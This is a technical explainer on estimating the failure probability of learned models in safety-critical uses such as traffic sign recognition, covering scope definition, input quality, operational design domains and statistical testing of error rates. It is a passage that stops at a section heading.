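# Model fit, data quality and scope compliance: three sources of uncertainty in data-driven models for safety-critical systems

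## Why an error rate is not enough, and the three sources of uncertainty

A data-driven model is a computer model whose behaviour is learned by an algorithm from examples rather than written as rules by a programmer. Neural networks are the best-known kind. Such models recognise traffic signs, look for cancer in medical images and trigger emergency brakes, and a wrong output in these uses can hurt someone. Developers cannot show that a data-driven model is right for every input, so a system that relies on one needs an estimate of how likely a given output is to be wrong. Engineers in this field call that probability the *uncertainty* of the output. In 2018 Michael Kläs and Anna Maria Vollmer, of the Fraunhofer Institute for Experimental Software Engineering (IESE) in Kaiserslautern, Germany, proposed dividing its causes into three: the limits of the learned model, poor input during operation,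 and use in a setting the model was not built or tested for.

The running example in Kläs and Vollmer's paper is a traffic sign recogniser that gets 0.54% of its test images wrong, so its answers are 99.46% certain on average. This is an excellent result for image recognition, but it means that the recogniser misreads one sign in every 185. Kläs and Vollmer doubted that a car that ignores one stop sign in two hundred would count as safe. Their main objection, though, was that an error rate is an average over many images, while the software in a car approaching an intersection has to act on the image it has. The chance of a mistake may be many times 0.54% in fog, with low sun behind the sign or with dirt on the lens, and far lower on a clear day. Once the car crosses into a country with different signs, the test result is no evidence of how well the recogniser performs there.

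### Why specification, review and proof fall short

Safety engineers make ordinary software trustworthy by writing down what it must do, reviewing the code against that specification and, in the most demanding cases, proving mathematically that the two agree. These methods require a complete specification, which nobody has for a learned component. Kläs (2018) explains in *Towards Identifying and Managing Sources of Uncertainty in AI and Machine Learning* that developers can specify only part of what such a component should do, because an algorithm generalises its behaviour from a sample of data. For example, nobody can write down which arrangements of pixels make a stop sign, so developers train a network to recognise one. Review is also difficult because the internal structure of a trained model rarely follows human intuition. Kläs and Vollmer considered formal verification impractical for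 complex models trained on empirical data. They added that the safety standards of the day, such as IEC 61508 and its automotive counterpart ISO 26262, dated from before machine learning was an issue.

It makes sense to speak of the probability that a trained network fails, even though it usually gives the same output for the same input. Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues (2022) explain in *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* that existing standards set no probability targets for software because software fails systematically, not at random. But engineers can still estimate how likely a remaining fault is to become active during operation, and they have good reason to do so for learned components, in which some faults almost certainly remain. That likelihood depends on which inputs occur, so a probability of error always applies to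 a particular population of inputs. It changes when the same model is used on foggy days instead of clear ones, or on American roads instead of German ones.

One response to all this is to keep learned models out of safety-critical functions. A recogniser could then show signs to a human driver, but a car could not rely on it to cross an intersection. Kläs and Vollmer preferred to enclose the model in a conventional system whose rules engineers can verify. The model supplies its output and the probability that it is wrong, and the surrounding system weighs that probability against the consequences of a mistake. It might use GPS localisation as a second source, or slow the car down to capture a few more images. Kläs and Sembach added the uncertainty wrapper in 2019, a separate component that estimates this probability for each input. The arrangement depends on the quality of this estimate.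 If the estimate were 0.54% for every input, the car would drive the same way in fog as in sunshine.

### Where the three sources come from

The classification follows the steps developers take to build a model. They first state the scope, which in the running example is traffic sign recognition from a passenger car, in all driving conditions, on public roads in Germany. They send out pilot cars to collect images for several months. Then they drop images that are very dark, blurred or full of lens flare, and normalise the rest. They divide the clean images into one set for building the model and one for testing it, measure the error rate on the test set, and report that rate when they release the model. The rate was measured on clean images from particular roads in particular months. Later images may be of lower quality or come from other places.

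*Model fit* is the error that remains even when neither of those things happens. A learned model only approximates the real relationship between images and signs, because it has a limited number of parameters and learned from a limited number of examples. Kläs divides this error, as statisticians do, into bias, variance and irreducible error. Bias is the systematic error of a model too simple for its task. Variance comes from which training examples the developers happened to collect, and irreducible error does not depend on the choice of model at all. More training data can reduce variance. A more complex model can reduce bias but raises variance, so developers look for a balance between the two.

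Nobody filters the images in a moving car, however. Rain, fog, a damaged lens or a lower-resolution camera will produce the kinds of images that the developers threw away, and the model will get more of them wrong. Kläs and Vollmer called this additional error "data quality uncertainty". *A Study on Mitigating Hard Boundaries of Decision-Tree-based Uncertainty Estimates* (Gerber, Jöckel and Kläs, 2022) uses the term "input quality", as the group's later papers generally do, although Fraunhofer IESE's undated web page *Artificial Intelligence* keeps the old name. The newer name is better, because "data quality" could also refer to the test data. To deal with this source of uncertainty, developers have to test the model on degraded images as well as clean ones, and the car has to measure the quality of its input while it drives to determine which error rate applies.

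*Scope compliance* concerns where the input comes from. Kläs treats an application scope as a statistical population with limits in time, place and subject matter, for example all valid traffic signs in Germany as seen from passenger cars in 2016. If a model tested on that population is used on roads in the United States, it is outside its scope and its error rate is unknown. Limits in time are easier to overlook. Germany introduced, changed or withdrew more than 40 traffic signs during 2017, so even a car that stayed in the country would have left the 2016 scope. Kläs regards this *concept drift*, a change over time in the relationship the model is meant to capture, as unavoidable in the long run for most applications, because test data can only come from the past.

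Kläs and Vollmer include a second problem under scope compliance. If the pilot cars drove only between May and October, the test set probably contains no snow-covered signs. A car on a German road in January is then inside the intended scope but outside the conditions the developers tested. Developers can find this gap by comparing the dates and places of the collected images with those the scope implies, but not by checking the car's location. By 2022, Kläs and colleagues had moved the problem to *test data quality*, listing representativeness among the requirements on test data. This arrangement is tidier because scope compliance then concerns only where and when someone uses the model, while the missing snow is treated as a defect in the evidence.

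### Why the layers are nested

Kläs and Vollmer drew the three sources as layers of an onion, with model fit at the core, then data quality, then scope compliance. They did so because the error rate at the core assumes that the test set represents the setting in which the model will be used, and that data quality is uniformly high in both development and operation. Randomly splitting a cleaned dataset nearly guarantees both during testing, but either assumption can fail in operation. The data quality layer accounts for poorer data, and the scope compliance layer for use in a setting the test set doesn't represent.

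If only the assumption about quality fails, the core error rate is still a usable starting point, and developers can measure how much a given defect adds to it. If the model is used out of scope, developers can no longer rely on the core error rate or the adjustments, since the extra error that engineers measured for rain on German signs is no evidence about rain on American ones. This is why model fit is the core layer, input quality comes next, and scope compliance is outermost. Model fit and input quality both concern how often the model errs under known conditions, whereas scope compliance uncertainty is the probability that the conditions are unknown. To turn it into a probability of error, someone must decide what to assume about inputs from outside the scope.

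Kläs and Vollmer described the core error rate as an approximate lower bound on the uncertainty that remains in operation. This is reasonable on average, as long as poor input makes errors more likely, but it may not hold for a single output. A large, clean, well-lit stop sign may be much easier to classify than the average clean test image, and the 0.54% error rate would then overstate the risk.

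### How the meaning of model fit shifted

In 2018, then, model fit meant error on clean data, but Kläs's overview from the same year is less strict. He says data quality accounts for the difference between the uncertainty that model fit explains and the uncertainty that testers observe, and he uses this difference to explain why accuracy varies within one test set. Such a test set must contain both good and bad images.

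By 2022 the name covered more than the clean images of 2018. Kläs and colleagues define a scope of "public streets in Germany" and use "model-fit-related uncertainty" for the probability that the model misses a stop sign in images from those streets. They estimate it on a representative sample of the whole scope, which has to include rain and fog because German streets have both. They ask for a test set of "perfect quality", but the requirements they list are that the data be new to the model, representative of the scope and correctly labelled. An accurately labelled photograph of a stop sign in thick fog meets these requirements. Jöckel, Kläs and colleagues (2023), in *Uncertainty Wrapper in the medical domain*, follow the later usage when they write that the overall error rate on a test set "considers only model fit uncertainty".

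The two meanings of model fit give different numbers. Suppose 90% of images are clean, and the model gets 0.5% of these and 5% of the degraded remainder wrong. Model fit is then 0.5% in the 2018 sense and 0.9 × 0.5% + 0.1 × 5% = 0.95% in the 2022 sense. An engineer who uses 0.5% as the error rate for the whole scope will understate the risk by almost half. One who starts from 0.95% and adds a penalty for bad weather will overstate it by counting the bad weather twice. Information about input quality should lower the 0.95% estimate to 0.5% for clean images and raise it to 5% for degraded ones.

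The older meaning of model fit is worth keeping because it separates model fit from the error caused by poor input. In this sense, model fit is the error that remains when the model gets good input from within its intended scope. The average error over a representative sample of the scope, including poor inputs, is better called the overall error rate within the scope. This rate combines the effects of model fit and input quality, and safety targets usually refer to it.

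### Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty, and a longer list

Much of the machine learning literature instead divides uncertainty into two kinds. *Aleatoric* uncertainty is randomness in the relation between input and outcome. *Epistemic* uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge, which more data or a better model can reduce. The distinction can help developers who can label only some of their images choose the ones that will teach the model most. *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning* (Gruber, Schenk and colleagues, 2023) cites experiments in which picking images with high epistemic uncertainty worked better than picking them at random.

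Kläs and Vollmer nevertheless found the distinction hard to apply to the quantification they had in mind, because the boundary between the two kinds of uncertainty is not sharp. They objected to finer classifications, such as the six kinds of uncertainty that Kennedy and O'Hagan distinguish for simulation models, because developers of learned models cannot reasonably measure each kind separately. They thought other classifications have no consequences for how anyone builds or tests a model.

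Gruber and colleagues, who are statisticians at the University of Munich, bear out the complaint about sharpness. They define aleatoric uncertainty as the variance of the outcome *Y* given the observed input *x*, written Var(*Y* | *x*), and epistemic uncertainty as everything else. Under this definition the roll of a die is purely aleatoric if one measures nothing about the throw, and involves no aleatoric uncertainty at all if one could measure every relevant physical quantity. So the boundary depends on which features the developers chose to record. The same holds for a blurred image. Let *Z* be the scene as it really is and *x* the blurred picture of it, and assume that the picture adds nothing about the sign for someone who already knows the scene. Then

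Var(*Y* | *x*) = E[Var(*Y* | *Z*) | *x*] + Var(E[*Y* | *Z*] | *x*).

The first term on the right is the average uncertainty that would remain with a clear view, and the second is what the blur adds. If *Y* is 1 for an 80 km/h sign and 0 for a 30 km/h sign, a clear view leaves no doubt about *Y*, so the first term is zero. If 70% of pictures as blurred as this one show an 80 and the rest show a 30, the second term is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. All of this uncertainty is aleatoric, because training cannot recover a digit that is missing from the picture, though wiping the lens might make the digit visible in a new one.

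Input quality can thus be a source of aleatoric uncertainty even when an engineer can fix it. Model fit also covers both aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. Kläs includes irreducible error, bias and variance in model fit, and Gruber and colleagues match irreducible error with aleatoric uncertainty, and bias and variance with epistemic uncertainty.

Metrologists, who study measurement, have a longer list. In *A metrological framework for uncertainty evaluation in machine learning classification models*, Bilson, Cox and colleagues (2025) distinguish five contributions to the uncertainty of a prediction: errors in the training data, classes that overlap given the chosen inputs, the choice of model, the estimation of its parameters, and measurement error in the new input. The first four would fall under model fit in the Fraunhofer scheme and the last under input quality. Use outside the scope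 is not a separate item, although they do mention that training data must cover the region of interest. This omission matters for a car, which can leave the region its developers had in mind. But the metrologists' list gives much more detail about why a model fits badly, which the Fraunhofer scheme explains only briefly, with little beyond bias and variance.

The traffic sign recogniser shows how the three schemes overlap:

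| Situation | Fraunhofer scheme | Aleatoric or epistemic | Metrologists' list |
|---|---|---|---|
| A clear image of a rare sign, with few examples in the training set | Model fit | Epistemic | Parameter estimation |
| Two signs that the standard camera cannot tell apart even on a clear day | Model fit | Aleatoric | Overlapping classes |
| Raindrops on the lens hide part of a sign | Input quality | Aleatoric for the lost detail; epistemic if the training images had too little rain | Measurement error in new input |
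| A model tested on German signs, on a road in the United States | Scope compliance | Mostly epistemic | No entry of its own |

The raindrops are hard to assign to a single source of uncertainty. If the developers retrain the model with rainy images, it will make fewer mistakes in the same rain, so "input quality" uncertainty depends on the model as much as on the weather. The term has also come to cover more than defects in the input. For detecting pedestrians, Gerber and colleagues consider the distance to the pedestrian as a possible factor. Jöckel and colleagues applied the scheme to models that sort blood cells by their fluorescence, and their "quality factors" include how densely other cells crowd around a given cell in the plot, and even the model's own classification of that cell. In this broader use, input quality means something like any measurable condition that changes the error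 rate within the scope.

So the boundaries in the Fraunhofer scheme become sharp only once a developer has decided which images count as clean and which situations belong to the scope. The claim by Gerber and colleagues that the scheme allows a mathematical separation of the three sources holds only given those decisions. The scheme does have an advantage over the aleatoric/epistemic split, because testers can count errors on clean images and on rainy ones, whereas computing Var(*Y* | *x*) requires the true relationship between input and outcome, which nobody has. Kläs and Vollmer proposed the scheme in a position paper with one worked example and left case studies for later, so in 2018 its usefulness was still a matter of argument. Its results also depend heavily on decisions that can seem routine. If a team loosens its filter for dark images, its model-fit error will rise and its input-quality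 error will fall even though the model is unchanged, so anyone interpreting the 0.54% needs to know where the filter was set.

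## Stating the intended scope and assigning each condition to a source

Before developers collect test images, they have to define the population of inputs to which the error rate will apply. "German traffic signs" is too vague, because one team could photograph motorways in summer and another could photograph mountain villages in winter, and both sets would fit the description. Developers can start with the limits Kläs uses, which are time, place and subject matter. For a system that can hurt people, it makes sense to add equipment and users, since the same road looks different through another camera or a dirty windscreen.

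For a recogniser that has to spot stop signs from passenger cars in Germany, a specification might begin like this:

| Part of the scope | Example wording | What the car can check |
|---|---|---|
| Place | Public roads in Germany | GPS position against a map |
| Time | Day and night in all seasons, for sign designs valid on 1 January 2026 | Date and clock |
| Equipment | Passenger cars with camera model A behind the windscreen | Part number at start-up |
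| Users | Owners who have the car serviced on schedule | Service record |
| Subject | Stop signs that apply to the car's own lane | Nothing directly |

The right-hand column matters because the car can only react to what it can measure. Gerber and colleagues use GPS coordinates as an example of a *scope factor*, a measurable property that shows whether use is within the scope. Software compares the car's position with the stated boundaries. If the car has no such check for a condition, someone has to guarantee the condition in another way or estimate how often it is not met.

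Developers also have to decide what counts as one case. Kläs and colleagues count images, but a car photographs the same sign many times as it approaches and needs to recognise it by the time it must brake. Missing the sign in one image out of 500 is a much smaller problem than missing it on one approach out of 500. The recogniser's input also matters. If it receives cropped pictures that another component has already picked out as signs, rather than the whole scene, testing it gives no information about signs that the other component overlooked.

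It is hard to tell whether data fit the intended scope unless that scope is written down. Jöckel and colleagues built no scope model for their blood-cell classifiers because, they reasoned, all their samples came from the intended scope. They did suggest age, gender and the usual range of fluorescence as possible scope factors. The samples came from 100 healthy donors, but doctors would use the cell counts to look for immune disorders. If the scope includes patients with such disorders, the study has no test data for that part of it.

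### Missed signs and false reports

The specification also needs a definition of failure. In the stop-sign example of Kläs and colleagues, the component fails if it reports no stop sign when there is one and does not warn that this answer may be wrong. They set the highest acceptable probability of this failure at 0.002. The failure can occur only when a stop sign is present, so the test set for estimating its probability needs only images that contain one.

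A car that misses a stop sign may drive into crossing traffic, while one that falsely reports a sign may brake without reason and be hit from behind. A single error rate does not distinguish between these failures. Suppose a test set has 100,000 images, of which 1,000 show a stop sign, and the recogniser misses 40 of these and falsely reports a sign in 60 of the others. Its overall error rate of 0.1% is well within the target, but it misses 4% of stop signs, twenty times the acceptable rate. If the testers doubled the number of stop-sign images and kept the total the same, the overall error rate would rise to about 0.14% with no change in the recogniser.

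In this example, the recogniser falsely reports a stop sign in 0.06% of the images without one. A camera that delivers ten images a second produces 36,000 an hour, so the car would get about 22 false reports an hour on roads without stop signs. These would probably cluster into fewer episodes because neighbouring images are similar, but the passengers would still notice. A rate per hour or per kilometre is therefore more informative for false reports, whereas a rate per approach suits missed signs. Developers need both figures because they can usually lower one by raising the other. A recogniser that reports a stop sign on weaker evidence will miss fewer signs but make more false reports.

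Jöckel and colleagues also kept the two kinds of error apart in their medical study. Wrongly including a cell makes the count too high, and wrongly leaving one out makes it too low. The researchers calculated a lower bound on the count from the uncertainty of the classifier's positive answers, and an upper bound by adding the uncertainty of the negative ones. In one version they built a separate error model for each kind of answer, which sometimes gave better estimates than a single model that took the classifier's answer as an input.

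### Sorting conditions by what the test data cover

Once developers have written down the scope and the failure, they can sort the conditions that might cause a failure. An error rate holds only for what the test data represent, so a condition that the data cover representatively can be a *quality factor*, a measurable condition within the scope that changes the error rate. Any other condition belongs to scope compliance, and the car should treat it as out of scope until someone has tested it.

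Covering a condition takes more than a few examples. Twenty pictures of one snowy sign in Bavaria do not represent snow in Germany. The snowy images in the test set have to resemble those that the cars' cameras will record on the road. They need not be as frequent in the test set as on the road, as long as the developers know the true proportion and weight the results accordingly.

*Trustworthy Execution of Industrial Agents* (2026) proposes making such checks routine by writing scopes as conditions that software can compare. The comparison has four possible results: one scope lies inside the other, the two overlap, they have nothing in common, or the answer is unknown. Evidence then counts only for the part of the claimed scope that it covers. If a team claims that its recogniser works all year, but its images date from May to October, the scope of the evidence lies inside the claimed scope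 and covers only half the year.

That team can collect images over a winter and make snow a quality factor, or it can exclude snow from the scope and have the car detect it. It should not list snow as a quality factor with the error rate for heavy rain. The data also lack images with road salt on the lens or the low midday sun of winter, so a car that checked only for snow would still rely on summer data on a dry December day.

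A camera fault that nobody has tested is also outside the scope, even if the car has quality factors that seem relevant. For example, the developers may have tested blurred and dirty lenses, but not a camera that freezes and keeps delivering its last good image. Because that image is sharp and bright, an uncertainty estimate based on sharpness and brightness will be low even as the car drives past a stop sign missing from the image. The developers can bring the fault within the scope by reproducing it in tests and finding a signal that reveals it, such as a timestamp that has stopped advancing.

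If a stop sign is redesigned after the recogniser was trained, no measure of image quality will detect the change, because the image itself may be fine. The specification therefore gives a date for the valid designs. The definition of failure limits how much retesting the developers have to do. If failure means missing a stop sign, they need new evidence when the stop sign itself changes. If it includes false reports, they also need it when any new sign looks like a stop sign. Many changes to other signs will affect neither kind of failure.

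Few photographs of a new traffic sign exist when it is first introduced. *Synset Signset Germany* (2025) provides 105,500 synthetic images covering 211 classes of German traffic sign, including signs first published in 2020. It uses a generative network to add dirt and wear, and simulates the lighting physically. Developers can use such images to train a recogniser before many of the new signs have been installed, and to test how sensitive it is to a particular change. Before treating the images as representative test data, they would have to show that the recogniser's error rate on them matches its error rate on photographs.

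A new camera model is outside the intended scope until the developers test it. It is easy to misclassify because resolution looks like an obvious quality factor. If the developers tested camera A at several resolutions, resolution is a quality factor for camera A. But camera B has a different lens, sensor and image processing, so a recogniser may do worse on its images even if they look better to a person. The developers could test camera B by mounting both cameras on the same cars for a few months.

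### What a wider scope costs

Moving a condition from scope to input quality can greatly reduce the estimated risk. Kläs and colleagues argue that nobody can test representatively on the endless variety of inputs outside the scope, so they assume that the model fails on every one of them. Let *w* be the share of stop signs that a car meets with snow on them, and *e* the failure probability without snow. If snow is outside the scope and the car has no way to detect it, then

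probability of failure ≤ (1 − *w*) × *e* + *w* × 1.

If the developers widen the scope and measure a failure probability *s* for snowy signs, *s* replaces the 1. Suppose that *w* is 0.5% and *e* is 0.1%. With snow outside the scope, the bound is about 0.6%, three times the target of 0.2%. If tests then show that the recogniser misses 4% of snowy signs, the bound falls to about 0.12%. The recogniser's performance in snow has not changed, but the developers no longer have to assume that it fails on every snowy sign.

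This improvement requires more data. A representative sample of 100,000 stop-sign images would contain only about 500 with snow, and the team would need to drive through a winter in several regions to get them. Someone has to label each image for snow as well as for the sign. Combinations of conditions leave even fewer images. If one snowy image in ten was also taken at night, the team has only 50 to estimate the error rate for snow at night. If 4% is too high for the car to drive safely in snow, the team will also need more snowy images for training, which it must keep separate from the test images.

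Assuming certain failure outside the scope is sometimes far too pessimistic. Kläs and colleagues treat a car that crosses into France as outside the German scope, although French and German stop signs look almost the same. The recogniser may well be as accurate in France as in Germany, but the developers cannot quantify its accuracy there without a sample from French roads.

A team can also narrow its scope to make the test results look better. If it excludes rain, the error rate within the scope will fall, but a car in Germany will spend many days outside it. *SoK* (2026), a review of how security evaluations of IT products go wrong, describes a similar temptation for vendors. If a vendor draws the boundary of an evaluation too narrowly, the certificate leaves out parts of the product that customers rely on, and buyers rarely check. Vendors under marketing pressure instead include more than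 they can support. The review advises asking at the start whether the team can produce evidence for everything inside the boundary, and this advice applies equally to learned models.

### When someone chooses the input

All these probabilities assume that inputs come from ordinary driving. They do not hold when someone picks an input to make the model fail. Researchers can find images that people read easily but that an otherwise accurate network gets wrong.

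Suppose there are 10,000 ways to place a few small stickers on a stop sign, and the recogniser misreads the sign with exactly one of them. If people put up stickers without thinking about cars, and every arrangement is equally likely, the chance of a misreading is 0.01%. An attacker who knows the bad arrangement will succeed every time. Ordinary testing estimates the average error over all arrangements, so it doesn't measure the risk from an attacker who picks the worst one. A larger test set helps little, because even 1,000 random arrangements would have only about a one in ten chance of including the bad one.

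Faded paint, ordinary graffiti and dents can therefore be quality factors if the test data contain them, but deliberate manipulation belongs to scope. The specification should state the assumption that nobody has altered the sign to deceive the recogniser. The car can hardly check this assumption, and past records are a poor guide to how often it will be false, because attacks could go from none to many within days of someone publishing a pattern that works. Adding known attacks to the test set gives an error rate for those attacks only, and a new attacker can choose a different one. The uncertainty estimate is also vulnerable, since an attacker can look for a pattern that leaves sharpness and brightness unchanged. Protection against such attacks therefore needs its own security argument, even if the average error rate is low.

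### Operational design domains

The *ADS guidance and interpretation document* from the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) defines an *operational design domain* (ODD) as the conditions under which a feature of an automated driving system is designed to operate. Kläs and colleagues use the term as a synonym for a model's intended scope. The two are close, but an ODD lists which conditions are allowed, and a model's error rate also depends on how often each one occurs. A fleet in the Alps and a fleet in Hamburg could share an ODD that permits snow and still have quite different error rates, because snow is more common in the Alps.

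An ODD may also leave out things that matter to a learned model. *Toward an Agricultural Operational Design Domain* (2025) lists the top-level categories of OpenODD, a format from the standards body ASAM, as scenery, environment and dynamic objects such as vehicles and pedestrians. The car's own camera does not clearly fit any of these, so the developers of a recogniser have to add it. An ODD may leave out human operators too. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) reports that researchers who adapted the ODD for autonomous ships added the capabilities of human operators and the fallback systems, and called the result an "operational envelope".

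OpenODD's restrictive mode excludes any condition that the author does not mention, and its permissive mode includes it. Restrictive mode fits the sorting rule better, because a condition that nobody thought of is unlikely to be in the test data, but it does not help the car detect such a condition. ASAM also requires a description to be measurable and verifiable, so "light rain" would need a limit in millimetres per hour.

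The main international standard for writing an ODD, ISO 34503 (*Road Vehicles — Test scenarios for automated driving systems*, 2023), sets out a hierarchy of static and dynamic attributes and a format for describing them. It applies mainly to automation levels 3 and 4, at which a car drives itself under stated conditions. At level 5 the ODD is unlimited, which would be very demanding for a learned model because the test data would have to cover every condition.

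Regulators have also added guidance recently. The European Commission (2025) published a second addendum to its interpretation of the EU rules on automated driving, which includes material on ODDs and the tests that approval authorities carry out. In June 2026, a UN forum approved the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems, according to *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (UN News, 2026). The UN received the draft of the binding version on 28 July (United Nations, 2026), and countries that belong to the underlying agreement have six months from the draft's notification to object.

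The accompanying guidance, UNECE's *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations* (2026), covers ODDs, safety cases and testing. The rules rely less on fixed pass marks than on the manufacturer's safety management, its safety case and monitoring after release, so the manufacturer is largely responsible for showing that its evidence covers the ODD. Under another UNECE proposal, authorities may run confirmatory tests within the ODD, at its boundary or outside it. Tests outside the ODD can show whether a car detects that it has left, but a few such tests cannot establish an error rate for all conditions beyond the boundary.

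*ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026), a proposal from WMG, a department of the University of Warwick, points out that there are dependencies between the values of ODD attributes as well as between the attributes themselves. Snow goes with low temperatures, for instance, so a team that checks its test data one attribute at a time may overlook combinations that are common on the road. A second WMG proposal notes that an ODD does not define how other traffic behaves. If lorries often stop where they hide a stop sign, the developers need to record this separately, because the model will miss more signs even though the ODD has not changed.

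Developers can also work out the operating conditions from data, as *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (2026) discusses. Doing this uncritically can be dangerous. For example, a description that closely followed the May to October images would leave out snow, which would be safe only if the people who sell and drive the car knew about the omission.

### General-purpose models

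A general-purpose language or vision model has no single task, and its users decide what to ask of it. Their requests are hard to predict from place, time and equipment, and nobody knows in advance how often each kind will occur. *Developing trustworthy AI applications with foundation models* (2024) deals with this by looking at the application built on such a model. The developers have to define the application's target function and domain before anyone can judge whether it is fit for its purpose.

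This works best for narrow applications, such as a language model that extracts drug doses from the discharge letters of certain hospitals. Developers can sample the letters, and a wrong dose is a clear failure. They can apply the sorting rule much as they do for stop signs. Handwritten notes are a quality factor if the sample covers them, and letters from a hospital that uses another template are outside the scope until someone tests them. For an assistant that answers any medical question, developers would have to guess at the population of questions.

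Failure is also harder to define in text processing, where, according to the 2024 guidance, it is not always straightforward to specify which outputs are correct. Developers often resort to a fixed test set with predetermined answers, and then have to ask how much of the intended domain it covers. The machine-checkable scopes of *Trustworthy Execution of Industrial Agents* would help where an application has clear limits, such as a range of temperatures or a list of machines. A scope such as "medical questions" has no such limits, and for many requests a check against it would have to return "unknown".

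## Measuring model fit by statistical testing

Once developers have defined the scope and what counts as a failure, they can draw test cases from the scope, run the model on them and count the failures. The share of failures is only an estimate of the failure rate in use. A recogniser that misses 0.2% of stop signs has more than a one in three chance of recognising all 500 signs in a test, so a perfect score on 500 signs is weak evidence that the failure rate is below 0.2%. A safety argument needs an upper limit on the failure rate that allows for chance in the test results.

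### From a count of failures to an upper limit

The usual calculation assumes that every case is a random draw from the scope, and that a failure on one case makes a failure on another neither more nor less likely. If the true failure rate is *p*, the number of failures *X* in *n* such cases follows the binomial distribution, and the probability of seeing *k* or fewer is

P(*X* ≤ *k*) = Σ C(*n*, *i*) *p*ⁱ (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed over *i* = 0 to *k*,

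where C(*n*, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* cases out of *n*. The Clopper-Pearson method turns this formula into a limit. For 95% confidence, testers look for the value of *p* at which the probability of seeing so few failures is exactly 5%. Any higher failure rate would make the result even less likely, so that value is the upper limit. If testers repeated the whole exercise many times with fresh cases, at least 95% of their limits would lie above the true failure rate. The 95% describes the procedure, and any single limit may still be too low.

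With no failures, the formula shrinks to (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To claim a failure rate below *p*, testers need (1 − *p*)ⁿ ≤ *α*, where *α* is 0.05 for 95% confidence, and therefore

*n* ≥ ln *α* / ln(1 − *p*).

For a failure rate of 0.002 at 95% confidence, this gives ln 0.05 / ln 0.998 = 1,496.4, so testers need 1,497 cases without a failure. At 99.99% confidence they need 4,601. For a small failure rate *p*, the two requirements are roughly 3/*p* and 9.2/*p*. Raising the confidence from 95% to 99.99% roughly triples the number of cases, whereas claiming a failure rate ten times lower takes ten times as many.

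A test that allows no failures is hard to pass even for a good model. A recogniser that misses 0.1% of signs, half the permitted rate, has only a 22% chance of recognising all 1,497 signs. Testers can allow one failure if they plan for 2,371 cases from the start. They cannot run 1,497 cases, see one failure and then continue to 2,371, because a recogniser with a true failure rate of 0.2% would then have two chances to pass, and would pass 7.6% of the time instead of 5%.

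A much larger test gives a good recogniser a fair chance of passing. For the stop-sign target of 0.002 at 99.99% confidence, Kläs and colleagues calculate that a recogniser passes if it misses fewer than 149 signs in 100,000 images. A recogniser with a true miss rate of 0.001 would miss about 100 and almost certainly pass.

### The limit behind the 0.54%

The 0.54% error rate in the running example comes from a real competition, the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark. In *Multi-column Deep Neural Networks for Image Classification*, Cireşan, Meier and Schmidhuber (2012) report that their committee of 25 neural networks got 68 test images wrong. They report a test set of 12,569 images, but *Man vs. Computer*, by the competition's organisers Stallkamp, Schlipsing and colleagues, gives 12,630 for the final stage. The smaller number probably comes from an earlier online round, because the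 training and test sets that Cireşan and colleagues describe have the same combined size, to within one image, as the full training set of the final.

The discrepancy hardly matters, because 68 errors are 0.54% of either total. The upper limit on the error rate at 95% confidence is 0.66% for both totals, or about one image in 150, and at 99.99% it is a little over 0.8%. These limits assume that all 12,630 images are independent, which they are not.

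### What more data or another model can change

Adding test cases tightens the limit but does not change the recogniser. To lower the failure rate, developers need to know whether the main problem is variance, which calls for more training data, or bias, which calls for a more complex model. If a model does well on its training images and much worse on new ones, variance is probably the main problem. If it does badly on both, more data of the same kind will probably not help much.

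The committee reduces variance because networks that start from different random weights make partly different mistakes, and averaging their predictions cancels some of them. On handwritten digits, the 35 networks that Cireşan and colleagues trained had an average error rate of 0.44% individually and 0.23% as a committee. On a set of small colour photographs, adding slightly shifted copies of the training images cut the error from 28% to 20%. Neither method would help with a sign so far away that the camera blends its digits into one grey patch, because that error is irreducible unless the developers change the camera.

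### Clean data, reused data and unrepresentative samples

The developers in the running example removed poor images before the test. The actual benchmark kept many images with low resolution, poor contrast, motion blur or reflections, so the 0.54% measured on it is closer to an overall error rate than to model fit in the narrow sense.

In other ways the benchmark is easier than driving. Stallkamp and colleagues took their images from about ten hours of video, all recorded on daytime drives in March, October and November 2010. They dropped every sign with fewer than 30 images and every class with fewer than nine signs. Their camera recorded 25 images a second, so the test excludes any sign that was visible for less than 1.2 seconds, perhaps because a lorry blocked the view. The committee also worked on images cropped to boxes that annotators had supplied. Inaccurate boxes caused two of the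 68 errors, and a car that has to find the signs itself may well draw inaccurate boxes more often.

Reusing test cases during development is harder to spot afterwards. Suppose a team trains 100 versions of a recogniser, each with a true error rate of 0.54%, and the versions fail on unrelated images. By chance, the best version will make only about 47 errors on the 12,630 images, and the team will report an error rate of 0.37%. Real versions tend to fail on the same difficult images, so the effect is usually smaller, but it always makes the model look better than it is.

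The benchmark's public leaderboard makes such selection easy, because anyone who uploads results immediately gets a score and a list of the misclassified images. The organisers held the final in a separate session at a conference, partly to prevent cheating.

Using the test results even once to choose a confidence threshold can make a model's error rate look too low. Cireşan and colleagues report that their committee makes only one error, a rate of 0.01%, if it rejects the 6.67% of images on which its confidence is below 0.94. They chose this threshold from the results on these images, so the error rate would probably be higher on new ones. Even if they had fixed the threshold beforehand, one error in about 11,700 accepted images would show only that the true error rate is at most 0.04%, with 95% confidence. A team using such a threshold should choose it on one set of images and measure the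 error rate on another.

The binomial calculation also requires a sample that represents actual use. The simplest method is to draw cases at random from the whole scope, but this requires a list of all cases, and no such list exists for approaches to stop signs in Germany. Kläs mentions several alternatives. In *stratified* sampling, testers divide the scope into groups, such as kinds of road, sample within each group and weight the results by the group's true share. In *cluster* sampling, they pick whole units at random, such as days or routes, and use the cases in them. Either method can suffer from *sample selection bias*, a systematic difference between the cases that reach the sample and those that don't. If test drivers stay at home during storms, for example, the sample will make the recogniser look better than it is.

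The weights can change the overall error rate considerably. In the benchmark, the committee misclassified 0.93% of danger signs but only 0.11% of the blue mandatory signs. If danger signs make up 80% of the signs a fleet encounters from these two groups, and mandatory signs 20%, its error rate on them is 0.8 × 0.93% + 0.2 × 0.11% = 0.77%. With the shares reversed, the same recogniser has an error rate of 0.27%. Setting a separate upper limit for each group would require enough test cases in every group.

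### Thirty images of one sign

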